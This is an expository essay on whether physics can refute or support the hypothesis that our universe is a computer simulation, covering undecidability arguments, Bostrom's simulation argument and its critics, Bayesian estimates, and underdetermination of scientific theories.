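Energy would not matter if simulating the universe were impossible in principle. Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, argue that it is. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A final theory of quantum gravity would be a formal system, with a list of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving consequences. Space and time would be among the consequences.
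2. The system would be consistent and able to express ordinary arithmetic.
3. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, some true statements in the language of such a system have no proof within it.
4. Some of these statements describe physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole.
5. Something that no algorithm can capture must therefore settle these facts, and it must be part of nature.
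6. A simulation only runs an algorithm, so it would leave these facts out.

They conclude that the simulation hypothesis is "logically impossible rather than merely implausible". To support the fourth step, they cite proofs that some questions in physics are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers every case. Two examples are whether a quantum material has a gap between its lowest energy and the next, and whether a system of many particles will settle into thermal equilibrium.

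The theorems are sound, but the fifth step doesn't follow from them. *Provability vs. Execution* (Redden 2025), a short published comment, explains why using John Conway's Game of Life. The game is played on a grid of squares, each alive or dead. A live square with two or three live neighbours survives to the next turn, a dead square with exactly three comes alive, and every other square is dead. No algorithm can tell for every starting pattern whether it will eventually settle down. Yet anyone with squared paper can work out what happens turn by turn. The undecidable question is about the pattern's endless future, and applying the rules never requires answering it.

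A computer simulating a universe likewise has to produce the next state, but doesn't have to prove every truth about the states it produces. To show that no computer could do this, Faizal and colleagues would need a physical process that depends on the answer to an undecidable question, such as an atom that emitted light only if a certain program would run for ever. Physicists know of no such process. The theorem about energy gaps doesn't describe one, because it concerns idealised materials of infinite size. For a finite crystal, a computer with enough time could calculate the gap to any precision.

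Faizal and colleagues also appeal to an argument by the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose that human mathematicians can recognise truths no computer can prove. Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff have suggested that uncomputable physics in the brain makes this possible. Aaronson doesn't believe them, and thinks that what physicists have learned about quantum gravity points towards a universe that a computer could simulate.

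### If physics is computable, and if it is not

Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, works out what follows if Aaronson is right about this. The *physical Church–Turing thesis* says that a Turing machine, an idealised computer whose memory never runs out, could calculate the future value of anything we can measure, given enough information about the present. Wolpert notes that nobody has proposed an experiment whose result would be impossible to compute, though he doesn't claim that our universe obeys the thesis. If the thesis is true, no experiment can rule out a simulation, because some program would produce every result we could ever obtain.

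Wolpert adds a second assumption, that a universe can contain a computer able to run any program. Such a universe can simulate any universe that obeys the physical Church–Turing thesis. Wolpert proves that a universe satisfying both assumptions can simulate itself.

A computer can simulate a universe that contains it, even though the simulation must include the computer, which must be running a simulation that includes the computer, and so on. Kleene's recursion theorem shows that a programmer can always write a program that has access to its own complete code, much as some short programs print their own text without reading it from a file. The program can therefore work out what a universe containing itself will do without anyone storing an endless stack of copies in advance.

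If people simulated their own universe, the simulation would lag behind, because calculating the next hour would take more than an hour. They would see themselves on the screen at an earlier time. The simulated people would be watching a screen too, and they could not determine by any measurement which level they were on. Wolpert thinks it is meaningless to ask which group is the real one.

Wolpert's proof shows that self-simulation involves no logical contradiction. It assumes that the computer has as much extra memory as it needs, and gives no reason to think that anyone could build such a computer. The proof is therefore compatible with Vazza's finding that the visible universe lacks the energy even to store a full description of a universe like itself.

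Wolpert also uses Rice's theorem to show that many questions about which universes simulate which are undecidable. The theorem says that no general method can take any program and decide whether its output has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. As with the Game of Life, particular cases may still be easy. Even the simulators might become unable to observe us. Programmers can run a program on encrypted data, so that only someone with the key can read the results, and Wolpert imagines simulators who lose the key to our universe. Their computer would go on running it, and we would notice nothing.

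The remaining possibility is that our physics is uncomputable. If physicists discovered this, they would know that no ordinary computer was simulating us exactly. But Aaronson argues that the outer world might have uncomputable physics too. "What, after all, is the halting problem to God?" he asks, referring to the best-known problem that no Turing machine can solve. So even if the undecidability argument were correct, it would rule out only simulators with computers like ours. The same objection applies to Vazza's estimates, since energy may be plentiful in the outer world or may not exist there.

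No observation can exclude every simulator, whether or not our physics is computable. Each claimed refutation rules out only simulators with the resources, physics or methods it assumes.

### What would favour a simulator over new laws

Evidence *for* a simulation faces a different problem, because new laws of nature might explain it just as well. Suppose astronomers found a cubic pattern in the cosmic rays, and a physicist had previously given a credence of 0.1 per cent to a simulation on a cubic grid, 1 per cent to a natural cubic grid, and the rest to worlds without such a grid, simulated or not. If both kinds of grid predict the pattern equally well and nothing else predicts it, her credence should rise to about 9 per cent for the simulation and about 91 per cent for the natural grid. She would have good reason to take the simulation much more seriously, but the natural grid would remain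 ten times as probable.

Physicists would need to find something that a simulator would explain better than a natural law to change that ratio. Beane and colleagues mention one possible example. A natural grid in space would usually violate relativity at low energies too, unless many constants had the right values. Today's lattice calculations avoid this problem because they treat time as another direction of the grid, and the extra symmetry preserves relativity. A cubic pattern at the highest energies, with perfect relativity everywhere else, would therefore be slightly better evidence for a program than for a natural grid. That advantage would disappear if somebody found a natural mechanism with the same effect.

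We would learn even less from most supposed glitches. Beane and colleagues suggest that the small energy of empty space could be a rounding error, caused by someone entering zero with too little precision. They admit that nobody can test this at present, and one could explain almost any small number in physics the same way.

A glitch that resembled a computer's would be more persuasive. For example, a physical quantity might drop to zero when it reached exactly 2⁶⁴ of its smallest units, as a computer's counter does when it runs out of digits. Or quantum computers made from atoms, light and superconducting circuits might all fail at the same number of operations, although they had nothing physical in common. Either discovery would suggest that the world works like a computation, but it wouldn't show that there was an outer world, because the universe might be a computation that nobody is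 running. Some physicists have proposed that the universe is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that follow fixed rules, like the Game of Life.

Scharf, in *Could We Force the Universe to Crash?*, proposes trying to crash the simulation we may be living in. We would build simulated worlds whose inhabitants built simulated worlds of their own, and so on, until the outer computer ran out of memory. If it crashed, we might have only a few microseconds to register the result. Scharf recognizes that the programmers could have guarded against this. We might then find it inexplicably impossible to simulate a universe, however powerful our computers were, and Scharf thinks this could itself be a sign that we are simulated. But our failure could also mean that we had underestimated how hard the job was. The programmers might even send us results from some other simulation, so that our attempt seemed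 to succeed.

A reader of Aaronson's blog raises a similar objection to every search for glitches. Anyone able to simulate a universe could easily write a routine that detects when the people inside have found a fault, rewinds the simulation and fixes the fault. The search could succeed only if the simulators were careless or wanted to see how we would react.

The best evidence that the world is simulated would be a message. Aaronson says he would have to revise his opinion if everyone saw a Windows crash screen across the sky, though he doesn't expect this to happen. Beane and colleagues mention a suggestion by the physicists Stephen Hsu and Anthony Zee that a creator could have left a message in the cosmic microwave background. The message would have to reach many people and instruments independently, because one person who hears a voice has more reason to suspect a hallucination.

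A message would also have to contain more than the claim that we are simulated, since a powerful civilisation inside our own universe could lie. Suppose the senders said in advance that the charge of every electron would change by one part in a million at noon on Tuesday, and it did. No new law of nature would explain why the change came on schedule. A god might be responsible, as Aaronson's comparison with older debates in theology suggests, but physicists would at least know that someone outside the known laws could alter them. If the senders then described how their computer worked, and physicists used the description to correctly predict faults that nobody had noticed, a simulation would be the best explanation available.

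Aaronson doubts that the question of whether we are simulated means much if no message ever comes from the simulators. He calls it "pre-meaningful" until someone gives him a reason to think otherwise. In their public discussion, Chalmers argued that the question is meaningful because, if we ran a simulation, we would know that the people inside it were simulated, even if they could never find out.

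## Whether physics can be used to argue that we are simulated

Nick Bostrom's case for taking seriously the idea that we are simulated starts from ordinary physics and doesn't require a message from the simulators or a fault in their program. If computers can become as powerful as the known laws seem to allow, their owners could simulate far more people like us than ever lived outside a simulation, and we might be among them. But if we are, the laws Bostrom started from are those of the simulated world, and the outer world may have different ones.

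### Counting observers

Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, argues that at least one of these claims is true:

1. Almost no civilisations at our level survive to reach a "posthuman" stage, at which they have most of the technology that physics permits.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisations are interested in running *ancestor simulations*, which recreate the mental lives of people in their own past or one like it.
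3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

Bostrom assumes that a computer would be conscious if it copied a brain in enough detail. Estimates of the computing this would take range from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. About 100 billion people have lived, for perhaps 50 years each, and a year has some 30 million seconds. Multiplying these numbers gives roughly 10³⁴ to 10³⁷ operations for all the thinking in human history. (Bostrom's paper gives 10³³ to 10³⁶, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.) A computer with the mass of a large planet, built from mechanisms that physicists already understand, might perform 10⁴² operations per second. Even on the highest estimate, it could simulate all the thinking in human history tens of thousands of times every second. Bostrom expects that simulating the environment would take little extra computing if the simulation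 used shortcuts.

Let f_P be the fraction of civilisations that reach the posthuman stage, f_I the fraction of those that are interested in ancestor simulations, and N_I the average number that each interested civilisation runs. If a simulated history contains as many people as an unsimulated one, the fraction of people like us who are simulated is

f_sim = f_P f_I N_I / (f_P f_I N_I + 1)

Suppose 1 per cent of civilisations reach the posthuman stage, 1 per cent of those run simulations, and each of these runs a million. Then f_P f_I N_I is 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 100, so there are a hundred simulated histories for every unsimulated one, and f_sim is 100/101, or about 99 per cent. If each ran a thousand, f_sim would be 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Bostrom expects N_I to be so large that f_sim can be small only if f_P or f_I is close to zero.

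To turn the fraction into a credence, Bostrom uses a "bland indifference principle":

Cr(we are simulated | f_sim = x) = x

If you knew that 60 per cent of people carried a certain gene with no visible effects, and you had never taken a test for it, your credence that you carried it should be 60 per cent. Bostrom thinks the same reasoning applies to whether we are simulated, provided that nothing in our experience shows whether we are.

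Bostrom sometimes words the third alternative as "we are almost certainly living in a computer simulation". The *Online Appendices for Reality+* point out that this doesn't follow. Someone who finds the three alternatives equally likely should have a credence of only about a third in being simulated, even if the third alternative is true. But she should be confident that either one of the first two alternatives is true or we are simulated. Chalmers would also add other ways to avoid the conclusion that we are simulated, for example that simulated people can't be conscious or that simulating them takes too much computing power.

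In 2026 the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz pointed out that the main premise of a simplified version of the argument is about simulated people in the future, while its conclusion is about us. If we create a trillion simulated people, we surely know that we aren't among them. Chalmers avoids this problem by making the premise cover humanlike beings wherever they live, as Bostrom's formula does. But our evidence for this general premise still comes from the physics of our own world.

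### Birch's objection

Suppose the pilot in the flight simulator finds a manual behind her seat. It explains how engineers build flight simulators and states that 99 out of 100 cockpits are in simulators. If she trusts the manual, she should conclude that she is probably in a simulator. But in that case the technicians probably put the manual there, and they could have printed any number in it.

Birch (2012), in *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*, finds the same difficulty in Bostrom's argument. It depends on two assumptions:

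- **Good Evidence:** scientific evidence supports claims about the fundamental physical limits of computation.
- **Impoverished Evidence:** my present evidence doesn't support any claim that bears on whether I am simulated, such as the claim that I have two real human hands.

Bostrom needs Good Evidence to have any reason to think that posthuman civilisations could run so many simulations, and the indifference principle does not apply without Impoverished Evidence. If the gene in the example caused red hair, you would look in a mirror to see whether you had it and ignore the 60 per cent figure.

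The two assumptions don't strictly contradict each other, but they do if we add a third, *Parity of Evidence*. This says that I know at least as much about my own physical make-up as about the limits of computation. To keep the argument, Bostrom would have to reject Parity of Evidence, and so trust physics about planet-sized computers that nobody has built while doubting it about the reader's own hands. Birch calls this selective scepticism. (If Chalmers is right, simulated people have real hands too, but Birch could make the same point with the claim that no outer computer is running them.)

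Birch considers several defences of this combination. One is that the outer computer must be at least as powerful as any computer it simulates, which gives us a lower limit on its power. Chalmers relies on a similar idea when he says that if our world can support simulations, so can any world that contains it. This would be a good reply if we had already built such a computer, but so far we have only calculated that one is possible, and simulators without a powerful machine could make our calculations come out that way. According to Birch, a simulated person can be sure only that somebody was able to run at least one simulation.

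Another defence comes from the philosopher Adam Elga. If a brain in a vat somewhere in our world had exactly your experiences, you might doubt whether you were the person or the brain. But the laws of physics and the evidence for them would be the same for both, so you needn't doubt the laws. Birch accepts, for the sake of argument, that this selective scepticism makes sense, but it requires the experiences to match exactly in every relevant respect. If you knew that the brain saw bananas in the wrong colour, doubting which one you were would also mean doubting the colour of bananas. Elga's reasoning would help Bostrom only if simulated people generally saw the true limits of computation, and we have no evidence about whether they do.

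### Reading the argument as a conditional

Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, replies that we don't need to know the physics of the outer world. If we aren't simulated, our evidence about computers is sound, and at least one of the three alternatives is probably true. If we are simulated, the outer world permits simulations. In either case, we should accept that one of the alternatives is true or that we are simulated.

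This is a good answer to the charge that the argument needs Good Evidence without qualification, but it is less helpful in showing how confident we should be that we are simulated. Birch shows why by changing the gene example. Suppose somebody tells you that 60 per cent of people carry the gene, but only people without it can rely on hearing the true figure. Birch sees no reason why your credence that you carry it should still be at least 60 per cent.

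What it should be depends on what carriers hear. Suppose you began by thinking it equally likely that 60 per cent or 10 per cent of people carry the gene, and that carriers hear one of ten figures at random. When you hear "60 per cent", your credence that you are a carrier should be only about 15 per cent, because carriers seldom hear that figure. If carriers always hear it, your credence should be about 64 per cent. (Birch's formal version leaves out what people hear. It uses only the bare statement that *if* you lack the gene, 60 per cent of people have it, and that statement does support a credence of at least 60 per cent. Birch's example is stronger than the formal version.)

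Similarly, given our evidence that huge computers are possible, we are likely to be in a simulation only if simulated people commonly see such evidence. People in ancestor simulations presumably would, because they would see the physics that the simulators' ancestors saw. But simulators might also invent worlds whose laws allow more or less computation than their own, and nobody inside a simulation can find out which kind of world is most common.

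Chalmers answers Birch with a different either-or argument. If our evidence about computing power is badly misleading, we are probably simulated, because a simulation is the most likely cause. If it isn't, the original argument applies and we are probably simulated anyway. The first half is doubtful, because evidence can be badly misleading without a simulator, as Kelvin's was about the age of the Earth. An unknown principle might make planet-sized computers impossible without anyone having deceived us. In his appendices, Chalmers concedes that simulations may take too much computing power, and that the argument can easily become one for doubting some scientific knowledge.

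### Reading it as a reductio

The argument doesn't have to rely on physics if it is a *reductio*, which starts from a set of beliefs and shows that they conflict. Someone might believe that physics is roughly right, that civilisations will run vast numbers of simulations of people like us, and that we are not simulated. The first two beliefs, with the indifference principle, make the third almost certainly false. Bostrom describes the argument in much this way in the FAQ, where we begin by supposing that things are as we think they are and then find reasons to revise what we think.

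Bostrom can use physics here without having to trust it afterwards, just as a mathematician can use an assumption in a reductio without believing it. But a reductio doesn't show which belief to give up. A person who finds the combination of beliefs untenable could conclude that she is simulated, that few civilisations ever run simulations, or that physicists have overestimated what computers can do.

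She might also reject the indifference principle. The philosopher Brian Weatherson has suggested that someone who really sees a desk has evidence, the desk itself, that a simulated person lacks. Chalmers replies that if nine out of ten zebras in zoos are perfect holograms, a visitor who knows this should be 90 per cent confident that the zebra she sees is a hologram, even if it is real. The example works because the visitor learned about the holograms from a source other than the zebra. But someone who asks whether she is simulated gets her figure for the proportion of simulated people from the world she is asking about, like the pilot reading the manual. This doesn't matter within a reductio, where she only supposes that the figure is true, but outside one Birch's objection applies again.

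### Self-refuting and unstable arguments

An argument refutes itself if its conclusion contradicts one of its premises. Bostrom's argument doesn't, because its premises and conclusion could all be true. We might live in an ancestor simulation whose makers copied their own physics faithfully. In that case, large computers are possible, most people like us are simulated, and so are we. Similarly, the pilot's manual could be accurate even though the technicians planted it.

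A set of beliefs is *unstable* if holding it takes away the reasons for holding it. Someone who trusts physics concludes that she is probably simulated. She then has less reason to trust physics about the outer world, and so less reason to think that she is simulated. If she goes back to trusting physics, the same argument applies again. Physics therefore can't give her a settled, high credence that she is simulated unless she has some independent reason to think that the outer world resembles ours, although this doesn't show that she isn't simulated.

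Carroll uses the phrase "cognitively unstable" for a related idea in cosmology, that we are *Boltzmann brains*. Some theories imply that random fluctuations will produce huge numbers of these brains, with false memories of an ordinary life. Anyone who concludes that she is probably one of them must distrust the physics that led her to that conclusion. Chalmers agrees, and infers that without this physics the idea is as improbable as it was at first, so we can dismiss it.

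*Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy* (Godfrey-Smith, 2023) rejects the last step. If the theories are right, many Boltzmann brains have the same reassuring thoughts and reach the wrong answer. Having found a reason for doubt, we can't simply return to normal. Godfrey-Smith thinks that suspecting a simulation is just as disruptive, because the doubt about our memories extends to every assumption about what the simulators want. The inquiry then stalls without refuting the simulation hypothesis.

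Godfrey-Smith still doesn't take the hypothesis seriously, for a different reason. The argument is supposed to show that our own picture of the world makes a simulation likely, so that picture has to include a believable motive for running enormous numbers of deceptive simulations. Neither research nor entertainment seems a good enough motive. Each time a defender answers "who knows why they'd do it?", the argument rests less on what we know. The objection is fair, but it amounts to accepting Bostrom's second alternative, so Bostrom could agree with it.

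### Comparing whole worlds

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has rebuilt the argument without the indifference principle. Carlsmith first points out a flaw in the usual version. When you picture a future full of ancestor simulations, you start with yourself and your surroundings, including the exact books on your shelf. No historian will know about those books, so none of the simulated shelves in your picture will match yours. If you take the picture literally, you aren't one of its simulated people. That conclusion seems too easy, since the books have nothing to do with whether anyone is simulated.

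Carlsmith therefore compares possible worlds, using the probabilities a reasonable person would give them before seeing anything. One world contains an unsimulated twenty-first century and nine simulated ones, and your bookshelf is in the unsimulated one. Nine other worlds have the same structure, but the shelf is in a different simulation in each. Nothing about the books makes any of these ten worlds more likely than the others, and you would see the same shelf in all of them. So you should give the world in which you are unsimulated only a tenth of your total credence in the ten. With a million simulations, you would give it about a millionth.

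This partly answers Birch. The ten worlds can have the same physics and differ only in where you are, so you have a reason to keep the physics and doubt your own place in it. But there are also worlds in which the simulators' physics is nothing like ours, and a full comparison would have to include them. The rebuilt argument also doesn't show that we are simulated, because you can accept it while giving all ten worlds a low credence and believing that few simulations are ever run.

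Thomas's *Simulation Expectation* gives another version of the argument and presents it as immune to the worries about selective scepticism and instability. Carlsmith explains it roughly as follows. Suppose that if we are unsimulated, there is a 1 per cent chance that our descendants will run a million simulations. Then for every 99 units of credence that we are unsimulated and nobody runs any, there is one unit that we are unsimulated and our descendants do. By the reasoning about the bookshelf, there must also be a million units that we are simulated, which makes a simulation 99.99 per cent likely. Carlsmith replies that we can instead reduce the 1 per cent to almost nothing. That is consistent, but it means becoming nearly certain that unsimulated people will never run large numbers of simulations, without having learned anything new about computers or civilisations.

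Carlsmith also has doubts about the rebuilt version. Even if physicists proved large simulations impossible under the known laws, simulators in an outer world with other laws might be running a trillion copies of people who had read the same proof. Anyone who read it should then expect to be one of the copies, unless that outer world was more than a trillion times less likely to begin with. Physical evidence against simulations would count for almost nothing, so the argument would no longer be an argument from physics. Carlsmith suggests blocking this conclusion by giving such crowded worlds extremely low prior probabilities, but there is no agreed rule for how low they should be.

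### Kipping's calculation

Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, objects to popular claims that the odds against our being unsimulated are a billion to one. These claims assume that somebody runs the simulations. Kipping instead compares two hypotheses. On the first, which combines Bostrom's first two alternatives, nobody ever runs simulations with conscious inhabitants. On the second, a single unsimulated civilisation gives rise to N simulated ones. Kipping gives each hypothesis a prior probability of one half and obtains

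P(we are simulated) = ½ × N/(N + 1)

The chance that we are simulated is 25 per cent with one simulation and 49.5 per cent with 99, and it never reaches one half. It hardly changes if we also take into account that we haven't created any such simulations ourselves.

In Kipping's model, simulated civilisations can run simulations of their own. If the original civilisation runs ten simulations, and half the simulated civilisations also run ten each, the first four generations contain 1, 10, 50 and 250 civilisations. About 80 per cent are in the last generation, whose share of the original computing power is too small for it to simulate anyone. Carroll sees a contradiction in assuming that simulations are possible and then predicting that we live where they aren't. Kipping replies that people in the last generation could still run impressive simulations without conscious inhabitants, and might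 reasonably infer that better ones were possible. Chalmers replies that we should count only people with experiences like ours, and that our world appears to be rich in computing power.

The one half in Kipping's result comes directly from the prior. If the second hypothesis has a prior probability of q, the answer is qN/(N + 1), so someone who starts at 90 per cent will finish close to 90 per cent. Kipping chooses equal priors because neither hypothesis is favoured in advance, but the priors this gives depend on how one divides up the possibilities. In 2003 Bostrom suggested spreading credence about evenly over his three alternatives, which would make the chance of a simulation at most about a third, so Kipping's supposedly sceptical figure is higher than Bostrom's. Kipping accepts that one half may be too generous, since the second hypothesis is much more complicated. The calculation also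 assumes that our existence is equally probable on both hypotheses. Some philosophers think that existing at all is evidence for a world with more observers, which would make a simulation more likely.

Published estimates of the chance that we are simulated vary widely. Chalmers puts it at 25 per cent or more, while Schwitzgebel puts it between 0.1 and 1 per cent. Bostrom now speaks only of a "substantial probability" and generally declines to give a number.

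In Kipping's model, if we began to run conscious simulations ourselves, the first hypothesis would be false, and we would almost certainly be simulated too. Running them would also support Bostrom against Birch, because an outer computer that was really running our simulations would have to be powerful enough to do so. We would still have to make sure that the simulated people were conscious and that nobody was feeding us fake results.

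## Rival theories that fit the same evidence: sceptical scenarios and serious alternatives

Bostrom tries to show that a simulation is likely, but a sceptic needs to show only that a simulated world would look exactly like an unsimulated one. In that case, nothing we observe can favour either, and the sceptic can ask why we believe the usual account of the world. Philosophers of science call this *contrastive underdetermination*, meaning that the same evidence supports more than one theory.

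The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces underdetermination with a shopping example. If you know that a friend spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each, you know that she didn't buy six oranges, but she might have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. A receipt would settle the matter, and new evidence has likewise decided between many rival theories in science. Tulodziecki (2025), in *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues*, gives the example of light, which some physicists explained as particles and others as waves until new experiments favoured waves.

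Rival theories would be more troubling if no experiment could ever decide between them. Such theories are called *empirical equivalents* because they make exactly the same predictions about everything observable.

### Newton's universe, at rest or moving

The standard example comes from Bas van Fraassen's book *The Scientific Image* (1980). Newton believed in absolute space, a fixed background in which every body has a true position and a true velocity, and he took the centre of gravity of the solar system to be at rest in it. Suppose that it moves at a constant velocity v instead. The position x of each body at time t then becomes

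x′ = x + vt

Every velocity changes by v. The distances between bodies stay the same because the vt terms cancel, and the accelerations stay the same because v is constant. Newton's laws relate forces to accelerations, and his gravitational force depends only on masses and distances, so every planet keeps the same orbit around the Sun. There is one such theory for each value of v. They contradict each other, since the solar system can't have two absolute velocities, but they all predict exactly what Newton predicted.

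Van Fraassen holds that science aims only at theories that are right about everything observable. Someone who accepts Newton's theory in this spirit doesn't have to choose a value for v. A realist apparently does, and has no evidence on which to base the choice.

### Recipes for making rivals

One example doesn't show that every theory has such rivals. The philosopher André Kukla thought that only a recipe that works on any theory could show this, and in the 1990s he defended several. Given any theory T, one can propose that:

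- T is false, but everything it implies about observable things is true.
- The world obeys T when somebody is looking, and a different theory the rest of the time.
- Powerful beings manipulate our experience so that T appears to be true.
- Another species has built an exact copy of our universe, including its unobservable parts, and the copy depends on a machine that they sometimes turn off for repairs.

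The last of these, which Tulodziecki describes, is very close to the simulation hypothesis, although the machine doesn't have to be a computer. People in the copied universe wouldn't notice when it stopped for repairs, because they would stop too.

The philosophers Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin attacked this way of arguing in 1991. They first objected that two theories are equivalent only at a particular time, because new instruments change what people can observe. Theories also yield predictions only with the help of other assumptions, as the physicist Pierre Duhem had pointed out, and those assumptions change. Newton's absolute velocity is an example. Many nineteenth-century physicists assumed that light travels at a fixed speed through an ether at rest in absolute space. With that assumption, the predicted results of experiments with light depend on the value of v. Michelson and Morley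 looked for such an effect of the Earth's motion in 1887 and found none.

Defenders of underdetermination can reply by comparing whole systems of belief, including all the extra assumptions, or by saying that a theory needs only *some* equivalent at any given time, not always the same one. Even if both replies fail, the objection doesn't apply to a perfect simulation, because it copies the instruments and everything else along with the planets.

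Laudan and Leplin also objected that equal predictions need not mean equal support. Suppose someone proposes that coffee cures colds and predicts that a patient who drinks it for several days will recover. The patient does recover, but this is hardly evidence for the theory, because colds clear up anyway. A theory can also gain support from evidence that it doesn't predict. Laudan and Leplin's example is Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny grains in a liquid. They say that atomic theory doesn't imply Brownian motion, but that statistical mechanics, the larger programme it belonged to, does. Brownian motion therefore supported statistical mechanics directly and atomic theory indirectly. A rival with the same predictions as atomic theory but no place in the larger programme would have gained no support from it.

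The philosopher Samir Okasha objected that this reasoning combines two principles that together imply that any evidence supports any claim. The first is that evidence for a hypothesis also supports any theory that implies the hypothesis. The second is that evidence for a theory supports everything the theory implies. By the first principle, evidence for Brownian motion would support the theory "there is Brownian motion and the Moon is made of cheese". By the second, it would then support the claim that the Moon is made of cheese.

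Probabilities give a better account of indirect support. For two rivals A and B and some evidence E,

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | B)]

The first factor on the right is how probable the rivals were relative to each other before the evidence, and the second is how much more probable the evidence is under one than under the other. E can support A indirectly because A can make E more probable without implying it. Brownian motion doesn't support the claim about the Moon, because that claim doesn't make Brownian motion any more likely.

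Now let A be an unsimulated world and B a perfect simulation of it. Both give every observation the same probability, so the second factor is always 1. Someone who begins by thinking A 99 times as probable as B will still think so after a million experiments. Laudan and Leplin's second objection therefore doesn't break this tie, though it is a good answer to many other alleged ties in science. The relative probability of A and B depends only on the first factor, and Bostrom's counting of observers is one attempt to say how large that factor should be.

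### The devil's bargain

Kyle Stanford accepts that Kukla's recipes produce rivals but denies that they reveal a problem about science. In *Refusing the Devil's Bargain* (2001), he says that they "exchange underdetermination for familiar philosophical chestnuts". A recipe that produces a rival to every theory can also produce one to the belief that there is a table in the next room. Descartes raised the same doubt in the seventeenth century, when he imagined an evil demon who deceived him about everything. Kukla's recipes therefore give no special reason to doubt theories about unobservable things. Tulodziecki finds throughout the debate that the more general an argument for rivals is, the less it threatens scientific knowledge in particular.

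Van Fraassen's example is different because it applies to only one theory. It adds a claim about absolute velocity to Newton's physics, and according to that physics nobody could have evidence for the claim. Stanford would leave the claim out. He also points out that if we believe a theory and one of these equivalents is true instead, most of what we believe is still true.

Stanford's verdict also applies to a perfect simulation. It would fit Aristotle's physics, the Core Theory and whatever replaces the Core Theory equally well, so it doesn't help us identify which parts of present physics are poorly supported. But it differs from Descartes's demon in two ways. Bostrom has offered a reason to think that simulations are common, whatever its faults, and nobody has done the same for demons. And if Chalmers is right that simulated electrons are real, most of our physical beliefs would be true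 in a perfect simulation. Like van Fraassen's moving universe, the simulation would then leave physics unchanged and add a further claim, in this case about an outer world. Physicists can follow Stanford's advice here too, by using the Core Theory without saying whether it is fundamental, as Carroll does.

The hypothesis that we live in an imperfect simulation makes some different predictions, so it isn't an empirical equivalent. McCabe (2005), in *Universe creation on a computer*, classes a perfect computer simulation with other sceptical scenarios such as brains in vats, but argues that the hypothesis that our universe is a program on a digital computer makes predictions and could be refuted.

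Whether Stanford's verdict applies to an imperfect simulation depends on how specific its supporters make the hypothesis. Beane and colleagues described a cubic grid and calculated how it would affect cosmic rays. Their proposal is an ordinary scientific hypothesis, and any tie between it and standard physics is temporary. If supporters respond to every failed search by proposing a finer grid, they are preserving the tie artificially. If they add that the simulators erase every trace before anyone notices, the hypothesis becomes a version of Descartes's demon.

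Stanford accepts that a few serious equivalents exist, and the best examples come from the physics of space and time. An observer can receive light only from events in her own past, which may be a small part of the universe. Manchak proved that, apart from some pathological cases, every model of the universe in general relativity has a rival with a different overall structure, and no observer could tell which of the two she was in. Roughly, the rival contains copies of everything each observer could ever see, joined together differently. Observers could not tell the two apart even if the laws we find nearby hold everywhere. Physics itself, rather than an imagined demon, implies that something may be permanently hidden. But the hidden part is the overall structure of spacetime, and being wrong about that would not make us wrong about the mass of an electron or the way a table holds together.

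Most philosophers of science don't think that a handful of examples from mathematical physics should make us doubt theories in general. Philip Kitcher expresses their view: "give us a rival explanation, and we'll consider whether it is sufficiently serious". This is a fair answer to Kukla, because the bare possibility of a rival counts equally against every belief and so gives no reason to trust physics less than anything else.

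### One theory in different words

Another response, called *identical rivals*, is that apparent rivals that fit the same evidence are often a single theory in different words. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine used an example to show that two theories can differ only in their wording. If someone swapped the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout physics, every textbook would look different, but it would describe the same world.

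Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, gives a general argument that we should expect this:

1. To prove that two theories make the same predictions, we need a manageable description of what each predicts.
2. Nobody can list all the predictions one by one, so the description has to use the theory's own central concepts.
3. A short proof must match the concepts of one theory to those of the other, which is likely to be possible only if their structures are very similar.
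4. If one theory contains something with no counterpart in the other, the predictions don't need it, since the other theory manages without it. It may therefore represent nothing real.
5. So any two theories that we can easily prove equivalent may well be versions of the same theory.

If Norton is right, pointing to two equivalent theories is a poor way to show that evidence can't decide between theories, because proving them equivalent gives us reason to suspect that they are the same theory. Heisenberg's and Schrödinger's versions of quantum mechanics looked very different in the 1920s, but physicists found they could translate each into the other. In other cases, one theory has an extra part. Lorentz explained the slowing of moving clocks by their motion through an ether. Einstein made the same predictions without an ether, and most physicists decided it was superfluous.

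Acuña's *Artificial Examples of Empirical Equivalence* treats absolute velocity the same way. Newton argued for absolute space using a spinning bucket of water. The water climbs the sides even after it has caught up with the bucket and is no longer moving relative to it, so Newton concluded that it must be rotating relative to space itself. In a version of Newton's theory developed by twentieth-century physicists, a body's velocity is always relative to something else, but its acceleration is the same for every observer who moves without being pushed. This explains the bucket without absolute velocity, so van Fraassen's infinitely many theories become one.

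Norton concludes only that the theories may be the same, and Lorentz went on insisting that his was different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* add that there may not always be a version that keeps only what two rivals share. Even when there is one, the original rivals count as the same theory only under some strong assumptions about how scientific terms get their meaning.

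A story by the mathematician Henri Poincaré, which Acuña retells, shows why someone might resist the identical rivals response. Flat creatures live on a disk that is warm in the middle and gets colder towards the edge, where it reaches absolute zero. Everything shrinks in proportion to its temperature, including the creatures and their measuring rods, so they don't notice the shrinking. If the radius R of the disk is a hundred times the length L₀ of a rod at the centre, the number of rods they need to reach a distance r is

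N = (R / 2L₀) ln[(R + r)/(R − r)]

Poincaré's creatures need about 55 rods to cover half the distance to the edge, 147 to cover 90 per cent and 265 to cover 99 per cent. They can never reach the edge, and they conclude that they live on an infinite plane with a non-Euclidean geometry. Then one of them proposes that the world is a finite disk on which everything shrinks as it nears the edge. The two theories agree on every measurement the creatures can make. In Poincaré's story, however, the disk is finite, and anyone looking at it from outside would see the edge.

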